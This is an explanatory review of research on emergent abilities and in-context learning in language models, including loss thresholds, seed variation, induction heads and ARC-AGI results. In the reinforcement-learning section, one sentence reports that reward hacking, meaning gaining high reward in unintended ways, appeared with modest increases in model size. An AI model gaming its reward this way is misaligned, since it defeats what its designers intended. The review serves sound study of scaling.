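In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues plotted test scores against pretraining loss instead of model size. They trained more than 30 models, with between 300 million and 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 benchmarks. On eight, scores improved from the start as loss fell. The other four were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and English and Chinese versions of a set of math word problems. On these four, the three models trained longest did no better than guessing until their loss fell to about 2.2, and then gradually improved. The 28 smaller models, which saw at most 500 billion tokens, remained close to guessing.

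Models with the same loss got about the same scores whatever their size. A smaller model trained on more text can therefore reach the threshold too, which helps explain why the size at which an ability appears differs between families of models. For a fixed amount of data, the threshold in loss translates into a threshold in size. If the power law for loss includes a floor *F*, a model reaches a threshold *T* when its number of parameters is

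*N* = *c* × (*T* − *F*)^(−1/*a*)

with *c* and *a* the fitted constants of the power law.

Du and colleagues repeated the analysis for the two exams with continuous metrics. The probability that the model gave to the right option also stayed flat until the threshold and then rose. The Brier score (lower is better), which had removed LaMDA's jumps when Schaeffer and colleagues used it, did improve before the threshold. But a model that gives each of four options a probability of 25% scores 0.75, and models that had not reached the threshold did no better than that. A model that is confidently wrong scores worse than 0.75, so its score can improve smoothly towards 0.75 if it becomes less confident, even if it doesn't learn any more answers.

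This is a good reply to the claim that metrics explain everything, although the curve bends rather than jumps. The figure of 2.2 applies only to this experiment, because loss depends on the training text and how the developer divides it into tokens. Du and colleagues caution that there may be no new thresholds for larger models to cross.

### The same model trained hundreds of times

Scaling graphs usually show one training run at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Rosie Zhao, Tian Qin and colleagues (2026) trained many models at each size, changing only the random seed, which determines the initial weights and the order of the training data.

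In the main experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers. The networks wrote their answers backwards and received hints about which digits lined up, because earlier work had found that this helps with longer numbers. They trained 200 networks at each size. At many sizes, the networks split into two groups, one that did well on the longer numbers and one that did badly.

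When scores fall into two clusters, gradual progress can look like a jump. Suppose that successful training runs score 90% and failed runs score 5%, and that the chance of success at five increasing model sizes is 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90%. The average score rises by 17 percentage points with each increase in size, from 13.5% to 81.5%. But a developer who trains one model of each size might get scores of 5, 5, 90, 90 and 90%, and conclude that the ability appears at the third size. Another developer might see it appear at the second or the fourth.

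The addition networks behaved much like this. The most common score jumped at a certain size, while the average score and the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. As size increased, the score jumped sharply for some seeds and followed a nearly straight line for others. The clusters remained when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any single token of the answer.

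One change was abrupt across the whole population of runs. Successful networks first appeared when depth increased from two layers to three, or when width reached two attention heads (the units that combine information from different positions in the text). Zhao and colleagues think this marks the minimum capacity for the task. Most runs succeeded only at larger sizes, so a graph of one run per size would make the required size look larger than it is.

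In a second experiment, networks were trained to count from one number to another, with 250 seeds at each size. As the networks got wider, average accuracy first fell and then rose. The successful runs kept improving with width, so the dip came entirely from a lower chance of success.

They also found clusters in language tasks. In one experiment, they trained small models to turn statements into questions. For a sentence like "The dog that doesn't bark does run", English speakers move the main verb's "does" to the front. A simpler rule, moving the first auxiliary, gives the ungrammatical "Doesn't the dog that bark does run?" The question examples in training fitted both rules. With three layers, most of the 80 runs scored around 70%, which suggests they followed neither rule consistently. With six layers, most scored 100% and some scored 0%, so the deeper networks were more consistent but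 did not all pick the right rule.

The experiment with the largest models used Qwen2.5, a family of open language models. Training these from scratch 80 times would have cost too much, so Zhao and colleagues randomized only the final attention layer and the output layer, then continued training on a mixture of news text and MMLU questions. When MMLU made up 10% of the mixture, the 500-million-parameter model's scores formed two clusters, one near 0% and the other at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored around or above 25%. The loss on MMLU answers also formed clusters, but the overall training loss did not.

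This last experiment is weaker evidence than the others. The runs shared most of their pretrained weights, so we can't tell from them how much complete pretraining runs would vary. The models in the lower cluster had failed to answer in multiple-choice format, so much of the difference is in format rather than knowledge. Zhao and colleagues suggest that learning the format causes the jumps on MMLU generally. But Du and colleagues found that scores on a reading exam with a similar format improved from the beginning, so format is probably not the whole explanation.

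The two groups also disagree somewhat about how well loss predicts ability. Du and colleagues report that models with equal loss have roughly equal abilities, while Zhao and colleagues report that runs whose training losses form a single smooth cluster can differ sharply on a particular task. Du and colleagues mostly had one run for each combination of model size and data, so they could not have measured this variation. Very small differences between runs may be enough to cause it. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* quotes a finding by Summers and Dinneen that changing one initial weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ can have as much effect as randomizing all of them.

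Nobody has trained a frontier model 200 times to test whether the largest models vary in the same way. If they do, scale changes the probability that a training run produces an ability. A single failure would then be weak evidence that a model of that size can't learn the task, and a single success would be weak evidence that every such model will.

### Abrupt gains in reinforcement learning

RLVR could also cause jumps, because a model learns little from it when every attempt fails. If a model solves a problem once in 10,000 attempts, a batch of 64 attempts has a 0.6% chance of containing a success. If it solves the problem once in 100 attempts, the chance is 47%. A modest improvement from pretraining could therefore turn a task that RLVR can't teach into one that it can. This reasoning doesn't establish that abrupt gains happen in practice.

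The direct examples that Nanda and colleagues cite come from older kinds of reinforcement learning, not from language models trained with RLVR. AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, acquired many human chess concepts between training steps 10,000 and 30,000, and rediscovered much of opening theory between steps 25,000 and 60,000. Pan and colleagues found that increasing the number of parameters by as little as 30% could lead to reward hacking, or getting a high reward in a way the designers did not intend. Only the second example concerns model size, and the behaviour that appeared was unwanted.

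### Forecasting a jump from smaller models

Pretraining loss is easy to predict from scale, but test scores are harder. A model's average loss can fall without the model improving equally at chemistry and arithmetic. On a multiple-choice question, the model can even switch from the right answer to a wrong one as the probability it gives the right answer rises. This happens, for example, if the right option rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while a wrong option rises from 0.28 to 0.42.

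Once models have begun to improve at a task, researchers can often extrapolate the trend accurately. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, took on the harder problem of predicting when improvement will begin, using only models that still guess. They noticed that fine-tuning on a task lets weaker models beat chance, and that more fine-tuning data lets still weaker ones do so. They modelled the score as

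score = *B* + *A* × max(*E* − loss, 0)

Here *B* is the score from guessing, *A* is the rate of improvement, and *E* is the loss at which improvement begins. Fine-tuning on *D* examples moves that point according to

*E* = *C* + *k* × (log *D*)ᵃ

where *C*, *k* and *a* are constants they fit to the data. They fine-tuned weak models on different amounts of data and then extrapolated down to the handful of examples that fit in a prompt. The value of *E* there is the predicted threshold for models without fine-tuning.

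Snell and colleagues tested this on four benchmarks where they already knew the true threshold, including MMLU and the English word problems. They used checkpoints of the open OpenLLaMA models, which have 3, 7 and 13 billion parameters. Their best estimates were within 0.1 nats of the true threshold on all four benchmarks. (A nat is the unit of loss when one uses natural logarithms, as in −ln *p*.) An error of that size can still mean a considerable difference in model size. If loss follows a simple power law with an exponent of 0.1, lowering it from 2.2 to 2.1 takes 1.6 times as many parameters. The range of plausible thresholds around each estimate also had a moderately long tail.

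In some cases the method worked with models trained with only a quarter of the computation needed to reach the threshold. This is useful to a developer planning the next model, but the forecast doesn't reach far ahead. By comparison, GPT-3's jump at three-digit addition came with a 13-fold increase in parameters. The method also assumes that one training run is typical of models of its size, but the work on random seeds suggests that a forecast should include the chance that a run fails to acquire the ability.

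A more basic limit is that researchers must choose the task in advance and have examples to train on, usually at least a few hundred. They can therefore use the method to estimate when models will start to solve a known kind of problem, but not to discover an ability that nobody has thought to test.

### What an unpredictable jump implies

Grokking shows how hard it is to tell from test scores alone whether a plateau will end. When Power and colleagues trained networks on *x*³ + *xy*² + *y* modulo 97, the networks memorized up to 95% of the table but did not generalize to the rest within 100,000 steps. The division network, trained without weight decay, had barely begun to generalize after that many steps either, but it eventually succeeded.

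This weakens a common objection to the argument that scaling can reach AGI, because a larger model may have an ability that a smaller one shows no sign of. But the unexpected arrival of past abilities doesn't show that the missing ones will arrive too. Someone who expects scaling to produce a particular ability needs evidence about that ability, such as an internal measure that is already improving or a fine-tuned model that can already do a little of it.

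That evidence is easiest to get for short tasks whose answers a program can check. It is much harder to get for learning a job over several months, because there is no ready supply of examples to fine-tune on and each attempt takes a long time to assess. Even if the chance of acquiring an ability rises, it could level off below certainty. In the grammar experiment, some runs learned the wrong rule even when every statement the networks practised copying had the structure that favours the right one.

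## How a network learns from examples in its prompt

Supporters of scaling rely on in-context learning to make up for whatever training left out. Brown and colleagues provided the first large body of evidence for it by training eight models of the same basic design, from 125 million parameters to GPT-3's 175 billion, and comparing their zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot scores on the same tasks. The few-shot prompts held as many examples as would fit, typically 10 to 100.

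### What the examples added

The table gives accuracy in percent on four of the tasks. In "cycled letters", the model receives a word such as "lyinevitab" and has to restore "inevitably". The analogies come from the SAT, an American college entrance exam, and have five options each. In LAMBADA, the model has to predict the last word of a passage, and in TriviaQA it answers factual questions.

| Task | Examples in prompt | 125 million parameters | 13 billion | 175 billion |
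|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cycled letters | 0 | 0.6 | 2.6 | 3.7 |
| Cycled letters | 100 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 37.9 |
| SAT analogies | 0 | 35.6 | 52.7 | 53.7 |
| SAT analogies | 20 | 30.5 | 53.5 | 65.2 |
| LAMBADA | 0 | 42.7 | 72.5 | 76.2 |
| LAMBADA | 15 | 22.0 | 81.3 | 86.4 |
| TriviaQA | 0 | 4.2 | 41.8 | 64.3 |
| TriviaQA | 64 | 7.0 | 57.5 | 71.2 |

On the analogies, going from 13 to 175 billion parameters raised the zero-shot score by one point and the few-shot score by almost 12. The smallest model did worse with examples than without them on both the analogies and LAMBADA. In another task, the model had to remove stray symbols from a word, turning "s.u!c/c!e.s s i/o/n" into "succession". GPT-3 scored 45% after a single example, while the 13-billion-parameter model scored 27% after a hundred.

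Brown and colleagues concluded that the gap between zero-shot and few-shot scores often grows with model size, which perhaps means that larger models are better at learning from a prompt. TriviaQA only partly fits this pattern, because its gap grew from 3 points to 16 and then shrank to 7. Examples can show a model how to format an answer, but they don't supply the fact a question asks for, such as who won a particular battle, so they may help less once the model knows more of the facts. All-or-nothing scoring can also account for part of a growing gap in accuracy.

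However, no model could reverse the letters of a word, and GPT-3 scored 0.4% on this task with 100 examples. The test with invented words was informal. The prompt defined a word such as "Gigamuru" only once, but it first gave one to five examples of other words, each with a definition and a sentence, so this was not pure single-shot learning.

Loss is a measure that doesn't depend on the choice of tasks. A model has more context for predicting tokens that come later in a text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that for a model of fixed size, loss falls roughly as a power law in the token's position. Larger models reached a lower loss by the end of the text and improved faster over the first tokens, which suggests that they need less context to detect a pattern. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) found a similar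 curve for video but not for images, where loss is highest for the first pixels and near the centre.

### Induction heads

The best-understood mechanism for learning from a prompt is the induction head, which continues a pattern by looking up what happened last time. Each position in the text has a vector (a list of numbers) that the layers of the network update one after another. An attention head computes a query *q* from the vector at the current position, and a key *kᵢ* and a value *vᵢ* from each position *i* it can look at. Its output is

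output = Σ *wᵢvᵢ*, with *wᵢ* proportional to exp(*q*·*kᵢ*/√*d*)

where *d* is the length of the query and the weights *wᵢ* add up to 1. The head therefore mostly passes on the values from positions whose keys match the query. In the jargon, it "attends" to those positions.

Suppose the text so far is A B C A. The circuit needs two heads in different layers:

1. In an earlier layer, a *previous-token head* copies information from each position to the next. The vector at B now also records that the token before it was A. The vector at C records B, and the vector at the last A records C.
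2. In a later layer, the *induction head* at the last A produces a query that matches any position whose preceding token was A. The key at B matches, so the head attends to B and raises the probability that B comes next.

A single attention layer can't do this, because the keys in the second step depend on what the first step wrote. The rule works for any pair of tokens, including random ones that never appeared together in training. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) also reports signs of a different version in GPT-2, in which the earlier head finds previous copies of the current token and passes on their positions, and the later head attends to the position after each one.

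Olsson and colleagues studied 34 transformers at successive points in their training. They measured in-context learning as the loss on the 50th token of a text minus the loss on the 500th. Early in training the difference was below 0.15 nats. Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training, it jumped to about 0.4 nats and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means the model gives the right token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was visible as a bump in the ordinary loss curve.

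Two interventions suggest that induction heads cause the sudden improvement in in-context learning. One-layer models normally never show this improvement. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that each key could include information about the preceding token, a one-layer model did show it, and deeper models showed it earlier than usual. They also removed individual heads from trained models and found that, in small models built only from attention layers, almost all in-context learning came from the induction heads.

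The evidence for large models is weaker. Olsson and colleagues didn't remove heads from their largest models, and had only about 15 snapshots of each model's training. Induction heads might be only one of several mechanisms that form at the same time because the network has just become able to combine the work of different layers.

Literal copying also explains translation and analogy poorly, but in a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that both copied random sequences and matched more abstract patterns. When one head was given an English sentence and part of its French translation, it attended to the English word to be translated next. Another handled lines such as "June lion: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depends on whether the line pairs a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. It put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the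 right category, even though the words were different. Because these are a few hand-picked heads, they show that such matching is possible, but not how much of in-context learning depends on it.

Copying can also make predictions worse. In the opening of a Harry Potter novel, "Dursley" follows "Mrs" twice before the first mention of "Mrs Potter". Models got worse at predicting "Potter" at that point once their induction heads had formed.

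The jump happens during training, and it happened in every model with at least two layers, so the most basic form of in-context learning does not require a very large network. In a training run as long as GPT-3's, a jump between 2.5 and 5 billion tokens would come within the first 2%. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) showed for a simplified transformer that the time until the induction head appears grows with the square of the prompt's length, so doubling the length roughly quadruples the time.

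The drop of 0.4 nats was about the same in small and large models, but this doesn't necessarily conflict with the results on model size. Olsson and colleagues point out that a drop of 0.4 is harder to achieve when the loss at token 50 is already low. A larger model may also have extracted much of what it needs before token 50, which would fit the findings of Kaplan and colleagues. And an average over ordinary text is a poor measure of performance on unusual tasks like unscrambling words.

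### Task vectors, Bayesian inference and gradient descent

To complete the prompt "hot → cold, big → small, fast →", the network has to work out how the words in each pair are related and apply that relation to "fast", because the right answer doesn't appear in the prompt.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found that a model can compress such a relation into a single vector. They ran a model on a prompt with examples and saved one middle layer's vector at the final arrow. They then gave the model a new word with no examples and inserted the saved vector at the same place. The model performed the task with 80 to 90% of the accuracy it had with the examples in the prompt. The method is a form of activation patching, in which researchers overwrite part of a network's internal state and observe what changes. Kendiukhov considers it better evidence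 than finding that a network encodes some information, because the network might never use that information. The tasks were simple ones that the models already knew, such as translating a word or naming a country's capital. The vector might be a new rule or just select one that was already in the weights.

The *Bayesian* account favours selection. Xie, Raghunathan and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, treated a prompt as evidence about a hidden concept that generated it. To predict well in pretraining, a model has to infer what kind of document it is reading, and a list of examples is one more kind of document. In a simplified form,

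P(answer | prompt) = Σ P(answer | task, question) × P(task | examples)

where the sum runs over all the tasks the model might be facing. P(task | examples) is proportional to how common the task was in training, multiplied by how well the task explains each example.

Bayesian inference can adapt after only a few examples. Suppose a model has to label film reviews "positive" or "negative" and initially assigns a 99% probability to the labels having their usual meanings and 1% to someone having swapped them. Under either hypothesis, each label has a 95% chance of fitting. Each example with a swapped label then multiplies the odds in favour of a swap by 0.95/0.05 = 19. The probability of a swap rises from 1% to 16% after one example, 78% after two and 99% after three. To a user this would look like rapid learning, although the model only shifted probability between two hypotheses it already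 had, and examples can't raise the probability of a hypothesis that starts at zero.

Xie and colleagues supported the account with proofs for idealized text and experiments on small networks trained on artificial documents. Larger networks did better at in-context learning even when their pretraining loss was the same as that of smaller ones, and in-context learning failed when the prompt used a concept absent from training. The artificial text was much simpler than human writing, so the results show that Bayesian inference can produce in-context learning, but they don't establish whether a language model works this way.

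The *gradient descent* account says that the network fits a small model to the examples while it processes the prompt. For linear regression one can show this in a few lines. The examples are pairs (*xᵢ*, *yᵢ*), and the aim is to find weights *w* that predict *y* as *w*·*x*. If *w* starts at zero, one step of gradient descent on half the squared error, with step size η, gives *w* = η Σ *yᵢxᵢ*. The prediction for a new *x* is then

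*w*·*x* = η Σ *yᵢ*(*xᵢ*·*x*)

An attention head that skips the exponential computes this kind of sum, with *x* as the query, the *xᵢ* as keys and the *yᵢ* as values. If the examples are (1, 3) and (2, 6), which follow the rule *y* = 3*x*, and the step size is 0.2, then the sum for *x* = 4 is 0.2 × (3×4 + 6×8) = 12. This is the right answer, and the network's weights haven't changed.

In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2023), von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues trained small transformers on regression problems and found that their behaviour closely matched this construction, with additional layers acting like additional steps of gradient descent. The evidence is strong for these networks, but they were trained only on regression, and a model trained on text might learn a different procedure. Language models are also often sensitive to the order of the examples, while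 the formula gives the same prediction for any order.

These accounts are compatible. A head that finds similar earlier cases could supply the evidence for a Bayesian inference, and a task vector could store the result. But they imply different limits on what a network can learn from a prompt. If a prompt only selects among tasks from training, in-context learning can't supply what training left out, although it may be able to combine familiar pieces in new ways.

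### Teaching a task or identifying one

Brown and colleagues raised this problem and suggested that the answer varies by task. GPT-3 must have learned to translate during pretraining, because no prompt contains enough French to teach it. They thought it more likely that the model learned from the prompt how to unscramble words, since such puzzles are probably rare in its training data and it could rarely solve them without examples. For arithmetic, they searched the training data for their 2,000 three-digit addition problems and found only 17. GPT-3's wrong answers also often looked as if it had failed to carry a 1, which suggests that it was trying to calculate. Both findings are evidence against memorized answers, but the model could still have learned how to add before it saw the prompt.

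The best-known evidence for identification comes from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022). Min, Lyu and colleagues gave models prompts containing examples of a classification or multiple-choice task, with the right answers replaced by random ones. Accuracy typically fell by only 0 to 5 percentage points, when it should have collapsed if the models were learning the task from the examples. The examples still helped by showing which answers were possible, what sort of text to expect and how to lay out the response.

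This finding depends on the model having already learned the task. A model that can recognize a favourable film review needs little help from the labels. If the labels were "foo" and "bar", which have no natural meaning, and were assigned at random, the model could do no better than chance.

Jerry Wei and colleagues (2023) tested how models of different sizes learn from labelled examples in a prompt in *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently*. In one test they swapped the labels, so that favourable reviews were labelled negative. Small models mostly kept to the ordinary meanings of the words, while large ones could follow the prompt and give the swapped answers. In another test they replaced the labels with unrelated words, and the larger models were better at learning the connection between the examples and their labels. Further training on following instructions made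 models better at using arbitrary labels but less likely to override the usual meanings of familiar ones.

*What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) separated the two abilities in a similar way, using random labels to measure how well a model recognizes a task and arbitrary symbols to measure how well it learns one. Recognition already worked in smaller models and didn't improve much with size or more examples, but learning improved with both.

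So the random-label result doesn't show that prompts can only identify tasks, and learning from a prompt, rather than identifying a task, appears to be what benefits from scale. That is good evidence for the third premise of the case for AGI. But the swapped labels differ only modestly from what a model already knows. As the Bayesian example shows, a model could handle them by choosing between two familiar hypotheses. Learning a rule with many interacting parts would require much more.

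*Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (Lu, Bigoulaeva and colleagues, 2023) concludes that in-context learning explains most supposed emergent abilities. It reports more than 1,000 experiments on 22 tasks, using models with between 60 million and 175 billion parameters. When the models had no examples and no training in following instructions, most of these abilities disappeared. The exceptions relied on knowledge of language or recall of facts. The paper suggests that instruction training works mainly by making it easier for models to use their in-context learning ability without examples.

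The experiments don't quite establish this. A model trained only to continue text may respond to a bare question with more questions, so it can fail a test of an ability it has. The explanation of instruction training is also a hypothesis, and the models tested predate those trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length.

The case for AGI presents emergence and quick learning as two observations. If the claim is right, though, they overlap heavily. Many of the benchmark jumps come from few-shot tests, and if improved in-context learning caused most of the jumps, counting both observations at full strength would count some of the same evidence twice.

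### Learning an invented grammar

*Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Das and colleagues, 2026) tested models on material they could not have seen in training. It used six invented formal languages, which are sets of strings that follow exact rules, each combining one of two grammars with one of three sets of tokens. To produce a string, a program starts with a single symbol and keeps replacing symbols according to the grammar, choosing at random when more than one rule applies. The paper's example string has a probability of 0.5²³, or about one in eight million, so a model is unlikely to succeed by memorizing whole strings.

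They tested 18 open models, with 0.5 to 13 billion parameters, on two ways of learning from the same strings. They fine-tuned each model on the strings for 50 passes and, separately, put the strings into the original model's prompt with no instructions. The number of strings ranged from 1 to 1,024. They scored each model on the extent to which its loss was lower on new valid strings than on invalid ones, some of which were only a few edits away from a valid string. Measuring this difference makes the two methods comparable, because prompting and fine-tuning can each shift a model's overall loss for reasons unrelated to the grammar.

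Most models did better on new strings from the same language after fine-tuning than with prompting. Models of different sizes did about equally well after fine-tuning, but their results with prompting varied a lot, and larger models tended to do better. This agrees with the pattern for GPT-3 and comes from a much cleaner task, though the largest of these models is small by current standards.

When Ghosh and colleagues tested the models on a language other than the one in the examples, neither method had an advantage, and both worked only if the two languages were similar. Success with prompts also depended on which tokens the language used, even when the grammar was the same. If the models had learned only the abstract rules, changing the tokens would have made no difference.

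The experiment is also relevant to the gradient descent account. Ghosh and colleagues compared the probabilities a model gave to strings after fine-tuning and after prompting. The two sets of probabilities were similar while the model had only partly learned the language, but diverged as it became more proficient. If prompting had the same effect as ordinary fine-tuning, we would expect the two sets to stay similar. The divergence doesn't rule out some other form of gradient descent inside the network.

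A defender of pure identification could reply, probably correctly, that pretraining on human language and code had already taught the models about nested structures in general. But that makes the dispute less of an either-or question, since people also learn a new grammar with the help of languages they know. The important question for AGI is how far a task can be from anything in training before in-context learning stops working, and tests on unfamiliar tasks address that more directly.

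### Whether size is what helps

When developers enlarge a model, they usually change several things at once. The smallest of Brown's models had 12 layers and GPT-3 had 96, so GPT-3 had more room to store knowledge and could perform more operations in sequence on each token. The extra layers could matter a lot for in-context learning. An induction head needs two attention layers, and theoretical work suggests that the number of layers needed to follow a chain (looking up A to find B, then B to find C) grows at least with the logarithm of the number of links.

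Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sample-Efficient In-Context Adaptation via Sleep*, tried to increase the amount of processing without making the model larger. They trained transformers with up to 1.2 billion parameters to pause and "sleep" after every 256 tokens. During sleep, the model runs those tokens through its layers again, one or more times, and updates the keys and values stored for each token, which an ordinary transformer doesn't revise. It then continues with the text at normal speed. The weights stay the same, so this is still learning in the prompt. The extra components add less than 2% to the number of parameters.

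The main test used code from 13 popular repositories started in 2025, after the training data was released. Lee and colleagues gave the model without sleep about 16,000 tokens of preceding code and measured its loss on the next 256. A 1.2-billion-parameter model with one extra pass reached the same loss with about 7,800 tokens of context, 2.10 times fewer. With three extra passes it needed about 6,900, or 2.39 times fewer, so most of the benefit came from the first extra pass.

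The gains also appeared on few-shot tasks. In one, models had to learn that "foo" meant a negative review and "bar" a positive one. Jerry Wei's experiments used the same kind of task, and GPT-3 reached only about 60% after 32 examples. The ordinary model gained less and less from additional examples, while the models with sleep kept improving. On tasks such as reversing or rotating words, the ordinary model often stopped improving.

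The models with sleep don't seem to have started with an advantage. They did slightly worse than the ordinary model on the first 256 tokens, before any sleep. On six standard tests with prompts too short to trigger sleep, the ordinary model averaged 59.0% and the model with three extra passes averaged 58.6%. The advantage of the models with sleep grew as they processed more text, and much of it appeared immediately after each sleep. This is fairly direct evidence that additional processing can improve learning from a prompt with almost the same number of parameters.

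This improvement required more computation. Training took about twice as much with one extra pass and four times as much with three, and reading a prompt slowed down by roughly the same factors. Lee and colleagues matched the models by training data, not by computation, so the experiment doesn't show whether a larger ordinary model trained with the same total computation would have learned better from its prompt. We also don't know whether the effect persists in models hundreds of times larger, which already have many more layers.

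These results count against the idea that in-context learning improves just because a network has more parameters in which to store knowledge. They are compatible with a broader claim about scale, because scale includes computation, and the better models used more of it. They also fit prosaic AI well, because sleep is a modification of an ordinary transformer. But a forecast extrapolated from parameter counts alone could miss gains from changes like this one, or wrongly predict gains for a model with more parameters but little more depth.

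## Tests of learning from few examples on unfamiliar tasks

Before language models, the standard test of one-shot learning was Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction* (Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum, 2015) used it to compare people with programs. In the best-known task, a person or program sees one drawing of an unfamiliar character and has to find another drawing of it among 20 characters. People chose wrongly 4.5% of the time, compared with 3.3% for a program that built characters out of pen strokes. That program also beat the neural networks of the day.

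Neural networks have since come close to perfect scores on recognition, often on an easier version that mixes characters from different alphabets. In 2019 Lake and colleagues reported less progress on the other Omniglot tasks, such as inventing new characters that suit an alphabet. The test is also narrow, because a system trained on 30 alphabets then only has to learn more handwritten characters.

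### A new rule in every puzzle

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet published a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, in which every task has a different rule. He wanted to measure how efficiently a system acquires skills rather than how many it already has. Each task shows a few pairs of grids, with at most 30 by 30 cells and ten colours. In each task, one rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the test-taker has to apply that rule to a new grid.

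Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026) mentions a rule that moves objects as if gravity were pulling them. The first grid of each pair might show scattered coloured blocks, and the second the same blocks piled at the bottom. The test-taker then gets another grid of scattered blocks and has to draw where they will land. This takes no language or factual knowledge, only basic notions such as objects and simple geometry.

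People need about 30 seconds for a task like this. ARC-AGI-2, which came out in March 2025, keeps the format, but its tasks combine several rules or steps and take people about 300 seconds. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the tests, tried the new tasks on more than 400 untrained people to make sure every task was solvable.

Bigger pretraining runs did little to raise these scores. According to the Foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models that answer without reasoning first still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026. Progress came instead from test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights during the test, and from models that reason at length before answering. Competitors using test-time training reached 53.5% on private ARC-AGI-1 tasks in 2024, and OpenAI introduced its reasoning models o1 and o3 around the same time.

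AI systems reached high scores on ARC-AGI-2 less than two years after its release. At the end of 2025, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 at 37.6%, for $2.20 per task, and a system built around Gemini 3 Pro at 54%, for $30 per task. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reported that Claude Opus 5 had reached 90.4% by July 2026. So the ARC results support prosaic AI in the wide sense, but they count against the narrower claim that larger pretraining runs are enough.

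### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. The prompt tells a model only that it is playing a game and should try to win. One of the games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols, and the player has to discover this by acting and watching what changes. The first level is easy, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

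The Foundation recruited 486 members of the public and had ten people try each game. It kept a game only if at least two of them finished it independently on their first attempt. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore doesn't mean that a typical person can solve every one.

The score depends on how many actions the AI takes. If the median person who completed a level needed *h* actions and the AI needed *a*, then

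level score = (*h*/*a*)²

An AI that takes twice as many actions as the median person on a level scores 25% for that level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Each level is weighted by its number, so the levels in a five-level game have weights of 1/15, 2/15, 3/15, 4/15 and 5/15. An AI that matches the median person on the first three levels and then gets stuck scores 6/15, or 40%. If it used twice as many actions on those three levels, it would score 10%. Using fewer actions than the median person earns a small bonus on a level, but the bonus can't raise the game's score above the total weight of the completed levels. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

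Only actions in the game count toward a model's score, so it can reason for any length of time between moves without penalty. To save money, testers stop a model once it has used five times the human number of actions, when a success would be worth at most 4%.

The original scoring rule was harsher. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, it compared each AI with the second-best of ten players and gave no credit for beating that player. The article reports a score of 0.25% for Claude Opus 4.6, while the Foundation's revised paper reports 0.50%.

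### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

A harness is the software that manages a model's memory, tools and context during a test. ARC Prize now reports results from two harnesses. Its Standard harness is the same for every company's models, while its Provider Adapter uses features that the model's developer designed for managing long tasks.

| Model | Date in 2026 | Standard harness | Developer's features |
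|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

The Standard scores for the last three models come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on results that the Foundation released in December. ARC Prize's *Results* gives the higher figure for Fable 5.2 without naming the harness, but its figure for Argon matches the adapter score in Faisal's report.

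Most of the rise came late. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, both released after the benchmark, scored 0.43% and 1.5%, according to the commentator Alberto in *OpenAI GPT-5.6*. The scoring rule explains part of the steep rise that followed, because an unfinished level earns nothing and squaring keeps the scores for inefficient successes close to zero. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that once a frontier model has worked out how a game functions, it usually plays about as efficiently as people do, although the Foundation had expected that models might need many more actions even in games they could solve. A model that gets somewhat better at working out the rules can therefore go from almost no credit on a game to nearly full credit, which also makes the rise steeper.

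### Why GPT-6 Astra got two scores

A game can last for hundreds of actions, and the harness prompts the model separately for each one. The Standard harness discards the model's hidden reasoning after every action and keeps only what the model wrote in its reply, so Astra had to choose what to note down and rebuild the rest of its understanding each time. It developed a shorthand for these notes. In a game with adjustable arms, one note was "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", which lists three changes in order.

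The Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets too long, it replaces the older parts with a condensed version (compaction). With the adapter, Astra no longer had to work out the same things repeatedly. On games Astra solved with both harnesses, the adapter runs were 3.66 times faster and used 49% fewer tokens.

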